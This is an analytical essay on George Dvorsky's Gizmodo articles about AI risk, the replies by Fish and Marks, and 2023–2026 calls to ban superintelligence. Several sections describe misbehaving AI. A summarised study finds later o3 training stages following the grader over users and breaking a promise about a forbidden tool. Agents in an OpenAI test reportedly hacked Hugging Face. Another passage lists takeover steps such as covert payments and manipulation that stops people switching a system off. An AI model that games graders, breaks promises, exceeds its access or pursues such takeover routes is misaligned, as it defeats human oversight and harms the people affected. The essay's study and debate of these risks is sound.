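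This is a good reply, because it is possible to know another person's wishes without sharing them. Loosemore's objection works better against stories in which people tell the machine in words to make them happy and it drugs them all. That machine has misunderstood happiness, and it would probably misunderstand many other things too. But the objection fails if the machine got its goal another way, such as through training that rewarded the wrong behaviour, because it can then understand what "happy" means as well as anyone does.

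Armstrong also disputed the belief that a simple fix will solve the control problem. People had suggested programming an AI to please humans, making it merely a tool, or writing love or respect into its code. He answered that each idea reduces the complexity of human values to one word or phrase, and that nobody has a definition of "respect" precise enough to program. He still thought many of these ideas were worth investigating. Dvorsky was more critical, writing that theorists were "at a complete loss" over how to constrain a superintelligence, and that researchers at Georgia Tech had "naively" suggested that AI could learn human values by reading simple stories.

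His treatment of the next belief, that superintelligence will destroy us, is the least consistent part of the article. He called this a myth because nothing guarantees it, but spent most of the section arguing that it is likely. McIntyre made the same point as Bostrom about self-protection, using the example of an AI told to maximise a company's profit. Dvorsky countered with Musk's idea that AI could police other AI, and added that developers might give a machine human values or an overriding instruction to be friendly. He had dismissed that sort of instruction as too simple a few paragraphs earlier. He seems to have believed that catastrophe is probable without a solution and that a solution may exist, which is reasonable but hardly shows that the belief is a myth.

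The last of these four beliefs is that a superintelligence would be friendly by nature. Dvorsky quoted David Chalmers, who had said that if Kant was right to tie morality to intelligence, an explosion of intelligence would bring an explosion of morality. Armstrong replied that there are many smart war criminals, and that intelligence only lets bad people do more harm. His example shows that intelligence does not guarantee goodness. The article goes further and claims that the two are unrelated in humans, which the example does not show, because a general tendency can have many exceptions. McIntyre made the safer claim that people would have to be very lucky for AIs to become more moral as they became smarter, and that relying on luck was a poor policy.

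Gizmodo printed two notes in the article. In one, it explains that Stuxnet and Flame, which Dvorsky had used as examples of dangerous AI, are not AI, though later versions might be. He had also used Stuxnet this way in 2013. In the other, Gizmodo says it changed the section on mistakes for clarity, but the section is still muddled because it is really about whether such a disaster would be a mistake at all from the machine's point of view. Other errors remain. Dvorsky wrote that AlphaGo had won two of the first three games when it had won all three, and he called the philosopher Chalmers a neuroscientist.

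### The rebuttal, and a proof in 2026

The blog World of Weird Things published a reply, *when every myth you’re trying to debunk isn’t actually wrong…*, on 15 March 2016. Greg Fish, listed on the blog's author page as its writer, had already disagreed with Dvorsky about AI on two episodes of a radio programme for sceptics.

Fish disputed Dvorsky's evidence that machines would match human intelligence, which was that they already matched or beat people at chess, Go, trading stocks and conversation. Fish argued that all of these tasks except conversation are repetitive, keep within fixed limits and have clearly defined right answers, which is why people built computers to do them. A program fails when it meets an unfamiliar task, whereas a human works out how to practise it. More victories at Go are therefore no evidence of progress towards the ability that matters, and nobody can say how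 far away that ability is, because scientists cannot agree on what intelligence is. Fish added that the programmers, rather than their software, had beaten people, and compared praising the program to praising a hockey puck for getting past the goalkeeper.

Most of this criticism of Dvorsky's argument is right. He conceded in the same article that DeepMind's system could not investigate anything outside Go. His better argument was that brains are physical machines, so nothing in physics rules out an artificial one. Fish dismissed this as a mantra and compared human-like AI to a warp drive, which may be impossible. The comparison is unfair because brains, unlike warp drives, already exist. But their existence shows only that such a machine is possible, not when it will be built or whether programs like AlphaGo lead to it.

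Fish also predicted that AI was on track to be a "glorified calculator, search engine, and workflow supervisor", a tool that could crunch the numbers on people's speculative ideas but do little that was original. Selman had expressed a similar doubt the year before, telling Popular Science that fundamental barriers might keep computers from becoming great mathematicians.

In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge had proposed in 1991. The conjecture says that a wave can become extremely concentrated at some moment but cannot stay that way, so its average concentration over a stretch of time is much lower than its peak. It implies two other famous conjectures, including the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how large the dimension of a set must be if the set contains a line segment of length one pointing in every direction.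 As 爱范儿's *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (2026) recounts, Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang had proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019, and Wang and Joshua Zahl had proved Kakeya in three dimensions in 2025. The model proved local smoothing in every dimension, which also settled Kakeya in every dimension. It wrote the proof on 18 October, and a version in the proof-checking language Lean was ready the next day.

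This refutes Fish's forecast. A search engine cannot find a proof that nobody has written, and the central step was a new auxiliary equation that made the problem tractable, not a calculation that someone had asked for. The puck comparison also fails, because none of the people who trained the model knew the proof, so they cannot have aimed the model at it.

Fish's criticism of Dvorsky's reasoning holds up better, because in mathematics, as in Go, software can check whether an answer is right. Gary Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, wrote of an earlier set of OpenAI results that month that the system might be a real step towards AGI or might have succeeded because answers in its field can be verified. He said OpenAI had published too little about its methods and failures for anyone to tell. Dvorsky had quoted Marcus in 2016 as saying that virtually everyone in AI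 expected machines to overtake people eventually. People also still have work to do after a system produces a proof. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to study them.

### Learning values and acting on them

Dvorsky's remark about stories looks hasty now that language models exist. They learn social conventions in great detail from enormous amounts of human writing, including stories, without anyone having to define "respect". Reading can therefore teach a machine what people value. With his mouse example, McIntyre raised the separate question of whether the machine then acts on those values.

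Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested something close to it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). Developers train a model partly by having a grader, usually another program, score its answers. The model may learn to pursue a good score instead of what its developers intended. This is difficult to detect because both goals lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. The researchers therefore put the two goals in conflict.

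They trained two copies of a model on invented papers, news articles and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, graders preferred one programming style and users preferred the opposite. In the second copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers measured how much more often the first copy used the style its graders preferred than the second copy did. The difference would be about zero if the model ignored both graders and users, while a large positive difference means that it followed the graders over the users. Other versions replaced the users with the company's leadership or a fictional EU regulation.

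Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed to increase capability and included no safety training. The later stages sided with the grader more than the earlier ones. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, with no grader involved, the difference stayed small. In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, then found that it could not finish the task without it. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise far more in a late version than in an early one.

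This supports McIntyre against Loosemore. The model had learned from the documents what users or developers wanted, and it often did the opposite while still being coherent enough to write working code. Training it to be more capable did not bring its behavior closer to their wishes either, which counts against the hope that AI will become friendly simply by becoming smarter.

The result still differs from the mouse case. Most of the tests concerned trivial matters of style, the preferences were invented, and the public never used these versions of o3. A model that follows its grader is also not indifferent to people in McIntyre's sense, because people choose what the grader rewards and can change it. This is less reassuring because the tendency may be hard to train away. Højmark and colleagues warn that punishing bad behaviour may teach such a model only what the grader now wants, so it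 behaves well as long as it thinks someone is grading.

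## The 2021 essay calling for a ban, and the debate since 2023

In 2016 Dvorsky listed the belief that superintelligence will destroy humanity as a myth about AI. By May 2021 he held that belief himself, writing at the start of his Gizmodo essay *How an Artificial Superintelligence Might Actually Destroy Humanity*, "I'm confident that machine intelligence will be our final undoing." The copy on Gizmodo's Australian site has no byline, but Robert J. Marks, who attacked the essay a month later, named Dvorsky as its author.

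Dvorsky set out to answer the objection, which he called ridiculous, that a very smart machine would have neither the motive nor the means to end humanity. He said he was not discussing two other objections, that superintelligence is impossible and that people could stop a machine that went wrong. He therefore largely assumed that somebody would build the machine and that nobody would be able to contain it.

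### The motive

Dvorsky's main explanation for why an AI might harm people is what Bostrom calls perverse instantiation, in which a machine achieves its stated goal in a way its makers never intended. Susan Schneider, a philosopher who directs the Center for the Future Mind, gave him the example of a paperclip manufacturer whose badly programmed AI tries to make production as efficient as possible and ends up turning all the matter on Earth into paperclips. That matter includes people's bodies, even though the AI has no hostility toward people.

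Bostrom's happiness example shows more clearly how this could happen. Suppose people ask a superintelligence to maximise human happiness, and it measures happiness by a certain kind of brain activity. Rewiring the brain's pleasure centres would produce more of that activity than any improvement in people's lives. Copying the brains into a computer might be more efficient still, because the machine could repeat the same five happy seconds forever. Each step scores higher on the machine's measure, so a more capable machine would end up further from what people wanted.

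In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom classed only the happiness case as perverse instantiation. He classed the paperclips as "infrastructure profusion", where a machine consumes everything within reach to pursue a goal that looks harmless. Dvorsky merged the two, although they call for different remedies. A better definition of happiness might solve the first problem, but the paperclip machine already has a correct definition of a paperclip and no reason to stop making them.

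Dvorsky also explained the danger less convincingly than his 2016 article had. He wrote that a superintelligence would "grossly misinterpret our wishes", but critics could reply that a machine that did so would not be very intelligent. The 2016 article had included the point that a machine could understand people's wishes and still not care about them.

One remedy is to give the machine human morals. Schneider objected that "to program in a moral code, we need a good moral theory", and philosophers do not agree on one. Dvorsky concluded that teaching morality to a superintelligence would probably not work. But philosophers who disagree about almost everything else agree that killing everyone would be wrong, and a machine that respected only that much would not cause extinction. Dvorsky also left out indirect normativity, which Muehlhauser had described to him years earlier as a way for a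 machine to learn what to value without a finished theory. He wrote little about the harder problem of making a machine reliably act on any moral view.

Manuel Alfonseca, a computer scientist in Madrid, suggested another motive to Dvorsky: a superintelligence might decide for itself that the world would be better without people. Neither man explained why it would decide this, so the suggestion adds little to the case.

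### The means

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, told Dvorsky that people could predict a superintelligence's actions only if they were equally intelligent. Dvorsky also quoted a more careful version of this point from Yudkowsky, who imagined being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky could predict that they would reach the airport even though he could not predict the turns. People might likewise foresee that a machine will achieve its goal without foreseeing how. The example does not show that the machine will harm anyone, because that depends on whether its goals take account of people's welfare.

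Yampolskiy thought people could still learn something by asking what a clever human would do to take over the world. An AI could earn money by trading shares, playing poker or writing, and pay people in cryptocurrency to work for it in secret. It could also rent computing power, and steadily gain wealth and influence. This is the most persuasive part of the essay because none of these steps requires new science. Dvorsky paired this argument with a scenario from Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, in which an AI called Prometheus manipulates people so thoroughly that those who resist cannot switch it off.

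Schneider added that armed forces may hand over decisions voluntarily, because people will be too slow to respond to attacks by machines. Dvorsky cited a 1983 incident in which a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported American missiles. The incident supports her worry well, because a human officer doubted the alarm and did not pass it on as a real attack.

The essay is much more speculative about how an AI with wealth and influence would then cause human extinction. Dvorsky thought the simplest way would be to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, probably with a swarm of microscopic machines that copy themselves. Nobody has built anything like this, and he gave no reason to think it would work on a whole atmosphere. Yampolskiy suggested that solving the protein folding problem, or working out a protein's shape from its sequence, could lead to an army of biological nanobots. DeepMind's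 AlphaFold had largely solved that problem six months before the essay appeared, and this has not led to such an army. Dvorsky's other suggestion, a virus that an AI keeps altering to defeat each countermeasure, depends less on technology that doesn't exist. He wrote during the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments were struggling against a virus even though it had no ability to plan.

### Possible and likely

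Together these arguments show that disaster is possible. A very capable machine can have a bad goal and can gain power in ordinary ways, and a sufficiently powerful one might find a way to kill everyone even if Dvorsky's swarm could never work. But nearly every step in the essay depends on words such as "could" and "might", so the arguments do not justify the confidence of the essay's first sentence.

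To show that disaster is likely, Dvorsky needed to argue that developers will probably build a superintelligence, that its goals will probably be dangerous despite their efforts, and that they will probably fail to notice or correct the problem in time. He asserted most of this without arguing for it. Bostrom had at least tried to supply the missing argument by giving a general reason to expect a machine to gather resources whatever its goal (summarised in Brundage 2015). Dvorsky described a machine gathering resources but left out that reason. He also quoted nobody who doubted the danger.

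He concluded in one sentence that the only option may be a worldwide ban on developing "near superintelligent AI, which is unlikely but probably necessary." This helps explain his opening line, since anyone who thinks that only a ban can save humanity and that governments probably won't agree to one should expect the worst. But his conclusion depends heavily on the claim that nothing else would work. A few paragraphs earlier, he had written that people have little choice but to try to give machines a moral code, so he had not entirely given up on that alternative. He did not say who would enforce the ban or how anyone would recognise a nearly superintelligent system.

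### Marks's reply

Marks, an engineer at Baylor University in Texas, replied in June 2021 with *Chicken Little AI Dystopians*, published in Mind Matters. He called the essay one of the most irresponsible pieces about AI he had read in five years. AI "is and will remain a tool", he wrote, like fire or electricity. He argued that people can misuse it or overlook its consequences, but that no harm it does will come from any intelligence or intent of its own.

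Marks defended this with three arguments from other thinkers. The physicist Roger Penrose argued that human mathematicians can recognise truths that no fixed set of formal rules can prove, so their understanding cannot consist of following an algorithm. The philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rulebook, and concluded that following rules is not enough for understanding. To pass Selmer Bringsjord's Lovelace test, a program must produce something that its designers cannot explain, and Marks said that no program has passed it or ever will. He reasoned that if computers can neither understand nor create, they cannot want to destroy anyone, and their dangers are the ordinary ones of powerful technology. In his view, engineers can make AI much safer, as they did electricity with circuit breakers.

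This reply exposes a gap in the essay, since Dvorsky never argued that superintelligence is possible. But Marks misread Dvorsky, claiming that he ridiculed people who think it impossible. Dvorsky had expressly said that this was not the objection he meant.

The arguments about understanding do not remove the danger, however. The paperclip machine only has to find effective steps towards its goal, which does not require an inner life. In Searle's own example, the person answers every question perfectly without understanding, and a system that can do that might also plan without understanding. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes as a myth the similar view that a superintelligence would need consciousness or emotions to threaten humanity. Penrose's argument, if it worked, would show a limit on what machines can do, but most logicians reject it because it assumes that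 mathematicians can know their own reasoning to be consistent. The AI proof of the local smoothing conjecture in October 2026 also makes it hard to maintain that computers cannot create anything, unless creativity means something other than producing original work.

The comparison with electricity is Marks's best argument, because engineers do learn from accidents, but it is also the one to which the AI agents of 2026 matter most. An agent is a system that chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal, often for hours. A circuit breaker works partly because electric current does not look for a way around it, whereas an agent may look for a way around an obstacle. In *Statement*, FLI's response to the United Nations debates of September 2026, Anthony Aguirre (2026) said that AI companies had already lost control of products that were escaping containment. The institute's example was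 an OpenAI test that summer during which AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A UN-backed scientific panel cited the incident when it warned that present safeguards were "unravelling".

Such incidents weaken Marks's assurance about safeguards more than his view of what AI is. He could reply that the agents are still tools even when they misbehave, because people built them and set their task. The hack also doesn't settle whether an agent understands anything, or whether one would ever pursue a goal that its makers had neither chosen nor accidentally trained into it. The damage to people whose systems an agent breaks into doesn't depend on any of these questions.

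### The two statements of 2023

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published another open letter. Its signatories asked AI labs to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. The labs were to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit. The signatories wanted systems to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", the same standard Marks had proposed for potentially harmful AI. Scientific American later put the number of signatories at almost 28,000, but the labs did not pause.

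Gizmodo's *500 Top Technologists and Elon Musk Demand Immediate Pause* covers the letter. The stored copy has a blank byline, so nothing links the report to Dvorsky. The report treats critics far better than his 2021 essay does. The reporter interviewed Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had signed the letter and feared that people could lose control of their future "much as gorillas have lost control" of theirs. The reporter also spoke to experts who had not signed. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said that language models imitate the form of human language without its depth of understanding. She worried that exaggerating their abilities would distract from more pressing problems. The linguist Emily Bender said the models produce plausible text with no commitment to truth and could flood the public with unreliable information.

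West's remark about understanding resembles Marks's use of Searle, but she drew a very different conclusion. Like the signatories, she wanted lawmakers to regulate the companies, because a handful of firms would otherwise decide how AI developed. Some of the report's evidence about what these systems can do is now out of date, such as ChatGPT's struggles with basic arithmetic, but the concern about who controls them doesn't depend on it.

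That May the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* said in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It recommended no policy. The organisers wanted to show how many experts took the most severe risks seriously, and people who disagreed about what to do could all sign such a short text. More than 350 technology executives signed, including Sam Altman of OpenAI. Gizmodo's *The experts tell us to be scared* later described them as "essentially begging the world to protect us" from their own work. A news index credits Gizmodo's original report on the statement to Thomas Germain, but no other source confirms that he wrote it.

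Scientific American's essay *AI Is an Existential Threat*, which is sceptical of the extinction scenarios, says worries about AI "peaked in May 2023", but they have grown considerably since then.

No article by Dvorsky about either document has come to light, nor has anything else he has written or said about AI since 2023. It is not clear whether he signed either document. He still works at Gizmodo, whose 2026 staff list names him as senior editor for science, on the science and spaceflight desk. Other people run the site's technology news, which may explain his silence better than a change of mind would, but he has not given a reason.

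### The demand for a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked for something much closer to what Dvorsky had wanted. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, as well as strong public support. One signatory, writing at Stuff, stressed that the statement called for a global ban, not another temporary pause.

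The Daily Beast counted more than 2,000 signatories at the launch. They included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the neural networks behind current AI, as well as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist. The Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. By July 2026 the total had passed 71,000, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

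Dvorsky's proposal was stricter. He also wanted to ban systems that come close to superintelligence, and he named no conditions for lifting the ban. Developers cannot be sure in advance how capable a new system will be, so a ban that begins only at superintelligence might come into force too late. But a wider ban forbids more useful AI, and FLI's campaigners want to keep AI tools that could improve health and prosperity. By making public support a condition for lifting the ban, they also give a reason for it that Dvorsky had not: a few companies should not make this decision for everyone, even if they could do so safely.

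Many countries prohibit human cloning, though nobody is known to have cloned a human being. These bans contradict a common objection to banning superintelligence, which Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* states in its subtitle: "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." A harder problem is defining superintelligence precisely enough for a court or an inspector to recognise it, and neither Dvorsky nor the 2025 statement solves it.

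In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar attempted a definition in a bill before the US Congress. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill would permanently prohibit any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules. Some violations would carry prison terms of up to 20 years. The permanent ban is close to Dvorsky's idea, though it would apply in only one country. One supporter, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called an "existential catastrophe" the most likely outcome if AI development continues on its present course, which is nearly as bleak as Dvorsky's opening line. Cappelletti considers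 the bill unlikely to pass, because Congress has struggled to agree on even much milder rules.

Other campaigners now ask for less than a ban. Aguirre called on every country to license AI companies, make them liable for harm and halt the most dangerous capabilities, particularly self-improvement. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a campaign led by popular online video creators, seeks a global slowdown through international agreements. Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) reports that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also support a coordinated slowdown, while Trump and his allies dismiss their concerns as overblown or self-serving.

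On 21 September, two days before Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared at the United Nations that AI must stay under human control. CNA's *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026) reports that the next day Trump rejected international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" and announced that the United States would rename artificial intelligence "super intelligence". The new name would make it even harder to say what a ban on superintelligence covers. A worldwide ban would have little chance without the United States, which is home to the leading AI companies. In early October, Trump instead announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

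By 23 November, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) was reporting further demands to stop the AI race, after the head of Meta warned that "superintelligence is arriving".
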